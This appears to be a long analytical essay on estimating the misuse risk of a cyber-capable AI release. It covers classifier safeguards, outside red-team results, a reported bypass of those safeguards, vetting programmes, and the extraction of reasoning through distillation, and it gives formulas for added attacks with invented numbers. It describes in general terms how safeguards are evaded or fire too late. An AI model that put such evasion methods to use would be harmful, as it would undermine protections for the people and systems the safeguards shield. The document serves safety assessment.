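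The second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe sends to it, so a harmful exchange that the probe misses goes through. If the probe sends on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the stages were independent barriers, would wrongly give 99.9%.

What the classifiers should block is a matter of policy. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

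1. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware.
2. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which professional security testers also do.
3. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.
4. Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches.

The classifiers should block the first two categories and allow the fourth. They also block much of the third as a safety margin. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers use that kind of search more often than defenders do.

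### The claim of no uplift over Opus 4.8

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. It reasons that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber capability tests, so Opus 4.8 took over and the results nearly matched Opus 4.8's own.

This is a good argument about users who openly ask for the kind of work in the capability tests. But those tests measure what a model can do, and they don't include anyone trying to hide the purpose of the work from a classifier, as a criminal would. The conclusion therefore also depends on how well the classifiers resist determined users, which needs separate evidence.

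Even occasional classifier failures could matter because the two models differ so much. Anthropic reports that on the test of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. If 10% of attempts got past the classifiers and the rest fell back to Opus 4.8, the average success rate would be 0.9 × 8.8% + 0.1 × 98% ≈ 17.7%, about twice the rate for Opus 4.8 alone.

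The claim also looks too strong for work that the policy allows. On the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so on 61.5% of targets. Since Fable 5.1 allows searches of source code, its users probably get some of that advantage. The comparison is rough because the test also includes the beginnings of an exploit, which Fable 5.1 should block. But Claude Opus 5 scored 79.4% and allows the same searches. Fable 5.1 may therefore give some uplift over Opus 4.8 in finding flaws but almost none over the best alternative already available, which is the relevant comparison for a misuse estimate.

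The classifiers may also fire late. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, the safeguards for the earlier Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The stronger model does the work until then. Those early turns may be mostly reading code, which would be worth little to an attacker. Testers could find out by handing each run to Opus 4.8 at the first flag and comparing the final score with that of Opus 4.8 working alone.

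### What the outside testers found

Anthropic hired two companies, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. It also reports results from Gray Swan's automated attacker.

| Tester | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak. Four exploits with the help of a second, less capable model. |
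| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be weaponised |
| Gray Swan, known vulnerabilities | 24 scenarios | No working exploits. Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes demonstrated them, which the policy allows. |
| Gray Swan, questions in chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information on two dual-use queries and no harmful ones |

The four exploits that Trajectory Labs obtained are the most informative result. Fable 5.1 supplied only help that Anthropic's policy allows, so the classifiers worked as intended, but the testers still reached their goal. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. This prediction could be tested by giving the same testers the same number of hours with only a weaker model. All the tasks involved publicly documented vulnerabilities, so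 the results are weaker evidence about unpublished flaws.

The tests in which no attack succeeded set only a loose upper limit on the true success rate. At 95% confidence, no exploits in 24 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 12%, and no successes on 100 harmful queries with a rate of up to about 3%. Both limits assume that the test cases are independent and typical of what attackers would try. The thousands of requests sent by the other two companies don't support a much tighter limit, because many belonged to the same few efforts.

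Seventy-four hours is about two working weeks for one person, and a criminal group could spend much longer. When Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, it exploited a Firefox vulnerability over five days of work, according to the security news site SC Media. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The protection therefore depends partly on how fast Anthropic finds and fixes weaknesses.

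On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company then suspended both models for everyone, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. The researchers had obtained a list of software flaws and a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the same results, so the bypass gave attackers little or no uplift. It trained a new classifier and restored access on July 1.

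Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how much capability the technique adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On this scale, the company's statement that it found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would still be true if it knew of one rated 3 (high).

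### Why recall is not the chance of stopping an attacker

Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of harmful cyber exchanges, so the test can't measure further improvement in recall, the share of harmful examples that a classifier flags. This result doesn't show that the classifiers would stop almost every attacker.

Testing a classifier on a fixed set of examples doesn't account for attackers who try something else after being blocked. Developers may also have trained the classifier on examples similar to those in the test set. The new classifier from June blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but an attacker would look for another technique.

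Recall is also measured on single exchanges, while a misuse attempt can involve hundreds. If a classifier has 99% recall and its errors are independent, an attacker who needs one answer has a 63% chance of getting it in 100 tries. An attacker who needs five answers and has one try at each has a one in ten billion chance of getting all five. Real errors aren't independent, but the same recall can clearly mean very weak or very strong protection.

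A better measure is the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues counted how often testers found a technique that worked on more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 such techniques in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers, and two in 226,000 against a newer classifier that reads each reply together with the request. The rate per query fell by about half, but with only two successes this could easily be chance. The time needed also suggests an improvement. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four techniques that worked on all eight questions against the older classifiers. They found only one such technique against the newer classifier, after 100 hours.

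These figures depend on who does the testing. For a later two-stage version, nobody in the bounty programme found a technique that got the model to answer all the questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two attacks that evaded the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An estimator who assumes full capability after a bypass will therefore sometimes overstate the risk. But the loss varied a lot between the two attacks, and a skilled attacker would look for an attack that reduced accuracy less.

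### What false positives cost defenders

Classifiers also block people who mean no harm. Anthropic accepted this when it gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model, and the classifier it added in June flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Opus 5 does.

A defender who is blocked while repairing a flaw has to continue with Opus 4.8, apply for vetted access, or switch to another company's model, which may have weaker safeguards. Any delay gives attackers more time to use the flaw. The classifiers could therefore increase the risk from attacks that don't involve Fable 5.1. An estimate for that release alone would leave out this increase, and none of the tests above measures it.

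False positives make a classifier's protection less likely to last, because customers complain and give the developer a reason to loosen the classifier. An assessor should record recall and the false-positive rate for the same threshold and date. Recall means little by itself, since a classifier that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

### Guidance on judging the evidence

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends five steps for developers:

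1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which threat actors they must stop, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming (having people attack the safeguards), tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should collect or check some of it.
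4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders review the justification.

For Fable 5.1, the probe and classifier are system safeguards, and the scheme that rewards people for reporting jailbreaks supports maintenance. An assessor who follows these steps should give the outside red-teaming more weight than the saturated recall test, because the red-teamers could adapt their attacks.

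The steps don't show how much protection is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a remaining challenge and points to one answer, a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't provide dangerous help, and a mitigation-based case is an argument that safeguards keep a capable model from doing so. Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.8 is a mitigation-based case because Fable 5.1's weights are capable of much more, though it resembles an inability case in that it compares test scores.

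### Turning red-team effort into risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a mitigation-based case for a hypothetical developer. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. It depends on three others:

- The assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
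- Risk from that route stays below the threshold while the developer maintains the safeguards and follows its response policies.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has succeeded with after a given number of hours. The red-teamers keep their accounts so that bans don't interrupt the work, but the developer adds time to their totals whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban.

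An "uplift model" then converts time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. If an attacker would make Q requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for n requests takes an extra time E(n), then

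p_protected(n/Q + E(n)) = p_unprotected(n/Q).

The attacker has the same chance of success but has to work longer. Uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack needs 60 requests at two a day, and that an attacker who completes them has a 20% chance of success. Without safeguards, the attack takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per request, it takes 90. Suppose also that 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes falls from 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1. If attackers would succeed 0.05 times a year without the model, its uplift falls from 0.75 to 0.05 successes a year.

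The safeguards in this example reduce risk because most attackers give up, not because the attack becomes impossible, so the result depends heavily on estimates of how long people would persist. Clymer and colleagues would get these estimates from specialists, and they acknowledge that the estimates are highly uncertain. They also list simplifying assumptions, some of them false, such as that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of overstating the risk.

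Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release, so the hypothetical developer keeps testing them and commits to correcting any dangerous deployment within a month. In an example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response would have come in time to prevent this.

The method suits slow projects by novices, such as an amateur's attempt to make a biological weapon. It fits Fable 5.1's cyber risk less well because an agent may finish the critical part of a cyberattack in hours, and Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle such fast threats. They also find it hard to make the case when a few requests can cause serious harm. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer would need a separate case for a state-sponsored group like the one in the 2025 espionage campaign.

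### Combining refusals and classifiers

An estimate also needs a number for how often the safeguards stop an attempt. Let c be the share of unrefused attempts that classifiers stop. With r as the share that the model itself refuses, total blocking is

b = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c).

With the earlier illustrative values of r, and an invented c of 0.8 in chat and 0.75 for an agent, this gives:

- Chat assistant: b = 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9
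- Agent: b = 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8

Of 100 harmful attempts, 10 would get through in chat and 20 with the agent. Most of the difference comes from r. If c were 0.8 in both cases, 16 attempts would still get through with the agent.

The outside tests of Fable 5.1 don't provide a value for c, because they count requests or tasks and don't separate the model's refusals from the classifiers' blocks. To measure c, testers can run the same simulated attackers as for r, set aside the attempts that the model refuses throughout, and count how many of the rest the classifiers stop. As with r, a single blocked message isn't enough to count an attempt as stopped.

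The formula is exact if c is measured on attempts the model didn't refuse. It is unreliable if c is the classifiers' success rate on all harmful attempts, because the model and the classifiers may miss the same attempts. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 100 attempts in chat and the classifiers, tested separately, would stop 80 of the same 100. If those 80 include all 50 that the model refuses, the classifiers stop only 30 of the other 50. The true c is then 0.6 and b is 0.8, so 20 attempts get through, twice the 10 that the formula gives with a c of 0.8. If the classifiers instead stop all 50 attempts that the model doesn't refuse, b is 1.

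The model and the classifier are likely to share weaknesses when the same disguise makes a request look harmless to both. The probe may be especially vulnerable because it reads the activations of the misled model. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, so combining them helps, but this doesn't show that either is independent of the model's refusals. Without data on unrefused attempts, the cautious choice is to set b equal to the larger of the two separate rates, which is 0.8 for chat and 0.75 for the agent.

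A blocked attempt on Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8, so it still has Opus 4.8's chance of success. Later review and bans are not part of b. They should lower the risk estimate only for harm that would happen after the developer could realistically act.

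## Estimating who will use the model and who will misuse it

If safeguards stop 90% of harmful attempts, 10 out of 100 get through, or 1,000 out of 10,000. A risk estimate must therefore include the number of malicious users as well as the blocking rate. The user population determines both how many malicious users there are and how skilled they are.

Let N be the number of people who can use a release, and f the share of them who would try to cause the harm in the threat scenario during the period of the estimate. The expected number of malicious users is

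M = N × f.

Two invented cases show how this works:

- Open release: 20 million users × 1 in 100,000 = 200 malicious users
- Vetted release: 2,000 users × 1 in 1,000 = 2 malicious users

The vetted release has 10,000 times fewer users than the open release but only 100 times fewer malicious users, because f, the fraction of users who are malicious, is 100 times higher. Someone who reused the open release's f would estimate 0.02 malicious users instead of 2 and might conclude that misuse by vetted users can be ignored.

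An estimator also needs a separate value for the share f in each scenario, because far more people would use a model to write scam messages than to attack a power grid.

### Why the malicious share may be higher after vetting

People join a general chat service for many reasons, but they apply for a restricted model because they want the restricted capability, which capable attackers also want. Suppose 2,500 people apply, 20 of them malicious, and the developer approves 2 of those 20 and 1,998 of the others. The vetting worked fairly well, rejecting 90% of the malicious applicants, but 1 in 1,000 approved users is still malicious because malicious people made up 1 in 125 applicants.

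The malicious users who pass vetting are probably more skilled than those who don't, so it helps to split M by skill. Suppose the open release has 200 malicious users, 10 of them skilled, and the vetted release has 2, both skilled. Vetting then reduces the number of people who can complete the attack from 200 to 2 if novices can do it with the model's help, but only from 10 to 2 if it still requires skill.

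Insiders, the dishonest employees of an approved organisation, are already counted in N, so f should include them even if the developer checked only their employer.

N excludes thieves who take over accounts, so the estimate needs a separate term for them. If S is the number of thieves who use stolen access for the harm in question, the total is N × f + S. If thieves take over 1% of the 2,000 vetted accounts in a year, and one in ten of them wants to carry out the attack, S is 2 and the total doubles to 4. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how access affects the risks and benefits of AI systems, lists stolen and leaked API keys among the risks of remote access. It also points out that a company hosting the model can monitor use and block people at any time, so a thief may not keep the access for long.

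### What threat reports reveal about f

AI companies publish reports about misuse they have detected, such as Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. These reports show that a certain kind of attacker exists and what that attacker wanted. They are much less useful for estimating f, because nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how many attackers it missed. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said the leading American companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had "mixed success".

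To estimate M from the number of banned accounts, an estimator has to multiply by the share of bans that were correct, then divide by the average number of accounts per attacker and by the share of attackers the company detects. Suppose a company bans 500 accounts in a year for attempted cyberattacks, 80% of the bans are correct, and each attacker has four accounts. If the company detects half of all attackers, M is 500 × 0.8 ÷ 4 ÷ 0.5 = 200. If it detects a tenth of them, M is 1,000. With 20 million users, f would be 1 in 100,000 in the first case and 1 in 20,000 in the second.

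A single attacker may use thousands of accounts. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts had 16 million interactions with Claude, probably to collect training data for a competing model. If one organisation ran all the accounts, counting each as a person would overstate the number of attackers about 24,000-fold. The accounts averaged only about 670 interactions each, so many of them may have looked unremarkable on their own.

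Trends are also hard to interpret. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, according to The Indian Express. The increase could mean that more people had become malicious, that OpenAI had gained users, or that its monitoring had improved. A value of f from an older model may also be too low for a more capable one, because attackers have more reason to try the more capable model.

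Given all this, an estimator should probably allow for f being up to ten times higher or lower than the best guess, which gives a range of 20 to 2,000 malicious users for the open release. Companies could help narrow this range by having testers pose as attackers on ordinary accounts, measuring what share of them the monitoring team finds, and publishing that figure with the number of separate actors banned from each product.

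### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users

Anthropic runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and several other models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; individual access covers one person |
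| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for professional evidence, such as a recognised testing accreditation. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

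Several of the rules target thieves and insiders. Organisations in the Defense tier must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From December 15, 2026, that tier no longer allows long-lived keys. The two higher tiers require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. The developer also keeps records of what members do, unless they are exempt from data retention.

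These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. They should exclude most impulsive attackers and make bans harder to evade, but a patient criminal with a real security career could pass them. Organisations also vouch for their own security controls, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to investigate applicants. An estimator should therefore use a different f for each tier.

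The number of approved applications is also a poor estimate of N, because a single approval on a Team plan gives Defense Access to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, and keeps the safeguards in other fields. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. At that time, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Biologists outside the programme have to use Anthropic's Opus models, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug development queries, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains.

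OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organisations:

- Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests.
- Daybreak Red, for advanced research and break-in tests, gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for cybersecurity.

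OpenAI verifies identity, monitors use, restricts what members may do and requires legal attestations. Since September 2026 it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make accounts much harder to steal.

Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as requests for help with chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Removing Sol's outer safeguards made almost no difference because its own training led it to refuse. A malicious person who gets into Daybreak Blue therefore gains very little over an ordinary user on these requests, but may gain more on defensive tasks that also help attackers, such as finding flaws.

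### When vetted users get different weights

GPT-5.6-Cyber completed more requests than Sol because OpenAI had trained it further, so deployment configuration alone does not explain the 93-point gap between the tiers. The successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026, also had further training. Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research.

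ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. On another test, which measured how many website flaws the models could find, they scored 40.3% and 32%, respectively. The first gap comes mainly from refusals, and the second may reflect GPT-6 Cyber's greater skill. Neither gap shows what would happen if OpenAI kept Astra's weights the same and relaxed its safeguards.

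An assessor should therefore give GPT-6 Cyber its own upper-bound test instead of reusing Astra's. Testers could measure the effect of the safeguards by running GPT-6 Cyber once as Daybreak Red customers get it and once with the safeguards of a general release.

The number of users is also changing. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to all of them within weeks, so a launch-day estimate of the number of users would soon have been too low. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

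### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both. The government first allowed back Mythos 5, the release with fewer safeguards, on June 26 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request. It called this a temporary step and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

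The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The wider concern, according to AsiaOne, was that hackers could use Mythos's ability to find software flaws to threaten critical computer networks around the world. Officials had become increasingly worried about this after Anthropic warned of it earlier in the year.

The order of return makes sense in terms of M. Mythos 5 went to a short list of known organisations, so even a high f would give few malicious users. Fable 5 would have gone to the general public, and anyone who learned the bypass could have used it. But this wider access is a reason to keep Fable 5 offline only if the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

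Many security experts thought it didn't. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He said almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis, and that the action would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

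His technical point is fairly convincing because Anthropic also found that weaker models could reproduce the results, although it had an obvious interest in saying so. But his point covers only the bypass that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 had no worse weakness or that Mythos 5 would be harmless in general release.

Restricting access by nationality is also a crude way to reduce f. The rule excluded defenders in allied countries but not American criminals. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, also objected to the process, because officials were choosing which companies got access without a law or any oversight.

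### Choosing the baseline

The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about the baseline, meaning what an attacker could do without the release. Someone refused access may give up or switch to another model.

Earlier tests often used the internet as the baseline. In trials described in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The difference between the groups' results measures how much Claude helps beyond those resources. But attackers today can also use other companies' models, so the same comparison would overstate how much withholding one model hinders them.

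Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone, 6% with the best other model they can get, and 8% with the model under assessment. The assessed model's uplift is 6 percentage points over the internet and 2 over the other model. The decision whether to restrict this release should use the 2-point figure, because an attacker who was refused access could still use the other model and have a 6% chance.

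Uplift over the best model already available can mislead when many companies report it. If five releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift, although the attacker's chance has risen by 10 points. Uplift over a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, is therefore worth reporting too.

The alternative has to be one this attacker could use, so GPT-6 Cyber is not a baseline for someone who can't get into Daybreak Red. If the other model has safeguards, the 6% should include the chance that the attacker fails to get past them. The attacker should also have the same skill, tools and budget in both cases.

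M should count everyone who would try to misuse the release, even if another model would serve them equally well. The baseline then determines how much each of them gains from the release. If an estimator leaves people with a good alternative out of M and also subtracts their baseline success, the estimate will be too low.

### Models with downloadable weights

Attackers who can't get access to a restricted model can use models whose weights anyone can download. These are often the most realistic baseline, because no company can deny anyone access once the weights are public. Releasing the weights is also the most permissive deployment, because the user chooses every affordance on the configuration record, including the tools, scaffold, memory and system prompt, and can remove the safeguards.

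Even a permissive hosted service keeps some control. Daybreak Red, for example, lets customers connect the model to a command line, web search and a computer screen, but doesn't let them train it further (OpenAI, *Daybreak Red*). Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also train it further. Solaiman and colleagues warn that malicious people can run such a model on their own hardware and adapt it with nobody watching.

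Cost still limits who can run the largest downloadable models. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the price of the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, and the price for DeepSeek v3 at $256,000. Renting computing power is often easier, and a small model derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. People who can't afford the hardware can also use the strongest downloadable models if they find a company that hosts them, and a simple chat interface opens the models to people with little technical skill.

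Nobody can measure N or f well for these models. One download may serve thousands of users or none, and private copies leave no account records. The developer also can't reduce M later by closing accounts. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from a working group convened by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens. That conclusion is based on expert judgment rather than measurement, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

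The developer has no safeguards to rely on after releasing the weights, so it has to test beforehand what a capable attacker could do with them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the downloadable models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges as a coding agent.

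The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High level in both fields. gpt-oss may have slightly extended what downloadable models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art among them. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

This is a better test of a downloadable model than running it as released, because it includes further training and tools. Comparing the model with other downloadable models also provides a realistic baseline. The test's main weakness is that OpenAI was judging its own product. The result also becomes less reliable over time, because people can apply better tools and training methods to the weights as they appear.

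### Copying through distillation

Attackers can sometimes reproduce a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, an ordinary technique, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, warns that someone who does this without permission can produce a student with the teacher's abilities but none of its safeguards. Even harmless outputs may be enough, because skills learned from ordinary coding can carry over to attacks.

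A model's step-by-step reasoning seems especially useful for training other models. In OpenAI's internal study, student models that learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning generally scored higher on cyber benchmarks than those that saw only summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI has therefore made the reasoning harder to extract. Automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

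Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, and OpenAI ran both tests itself. A large campaign can also collect plenty of material even at a low success rate. If each of the 16 million interactions in the case Anthropic disclosed had been an extraction attempt with a 0.2% chance of success, about 32,000 would have succeeded. The protections still leave the final answers available for training.

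Distillation makes M harder to estimate because a single customer can create a model that thousands of other people use. Those people aren't counted among the original release's users, and the original developer can't monitor or ban them. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation campaigns, but the number of accounts doesn't measure how many student models they produced or how good those models were.

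Anyone estimating misuse risk should treat a successful distilled copy much like leaked weights for a weaker model. They need to estimate how likely someone is to make a copy, how much of the original model's ability it would keep, and how many people could then use it. A copy that becomes public also raises the baseline for later releases, since attackers who were refused access to the original could use the copy.

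### What vetting withholds from defenders

Defenders complain that vetting and safeguards keep useful tools from them while attackers use models that have neither. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the most advanced models. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch's coverage, reports that some security researchers later said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who have downloadable models with their guardrails removed.

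OpenAI's figures support part of the complaint, since Daybreak Blue members could get help with only 2.0% of the advanced requests. They can apply for Daybreak Red, but a small team may not qualify or may have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but has said that high demand is slowing reviews.

The withheld tools also appear to be valuable. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. A criminal with the same access could have kept those flaws secret and used them. At a conference in December 2026, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, explained restrictions by saying that the abilities that help to find and repair flaws also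 help to exploit them, so the company has to be "extra careful", EdexLive reports.

Whether vetting reduces harm overall depends on both the attackers and the defenders it excludes. Suppose vetting prevents four successful attacks a year by excluding attackers, but three others succeed that defenders would have prevented with access to the model. The net effect is one fewer successful attack a year, although an estimate that counted only misuse of the model would show four fewer. If most of the excluded attackers could do nearly as well with a downloadable model, vetting might prevent only two attacks and do more harm than good.

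## Combining the factors into an estimate for each configuration

A rough estimate of what a release adds to misuse needs four numbers: how many people try, how often something stops them, how likely they are to succeed with the model, and how likely they would be without it. Together they give the number of successful attacks per year that would not have happened without the release.

### The formula

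M is again the expected number of malicious users, here in one year, and the formula assumes that each makes one attempt. The other terms are:

- b, the share of attempts that refusals and classifiers together stop;
- s, the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds with the tools and scaffold that the release allows;
- s0, the chance that the same person would succeed with other available means, such as a downloadable model.

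Without the release, these people would carry out M × s0 successful attacks. With it, the unblocked share succeeds at the rate s, and the blocked share falls back to s0, which gives a total of

M × [(1 − b) × s + b × s0].

Subtracting the M × s0 attacks that would have happened anyway leaves

added attacks per year = M × (1 − b) × (s − s0).

Blocked users add nothing to the result, because they do as well as they would have without the release. Forgetting to subtract s0 overstates the risk, most of all when the model gives little help. For the chat assistant in the example below, this mistake would triple the estimate, from 0.2 to 0.6.

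### Four configurations of the same weights

Every number in this example is invented for illustration. M comes from the user populations for an open and a vetted release. s comes from the five-step attack, which succeeded about 3% of the time with a chat assistant and 10% with an agent's tools. b comes from the refusal and classifier rates, and removing the classifiers leaves only the agent's own refusals, so b falls to 0.2. The baseline s0 is 0.02 throughout.

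| Configuration | M | b | s | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chat | 200 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 200 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.2 |
| Open agent | 200 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 200 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 3.2 |
| Open agent without classifiers | 200 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 200 × 0.8 × 0.08 = 12.8 |
| Agent without classifiers, vetted users only | 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.128 |

The open agent adds 16 times as many attacks as the open chat assistant because twice as many attempts get past the safeguards and each of those attempts gains eight times as much over the baseline. Removing the classifiers then quadruples the number of added attacks.

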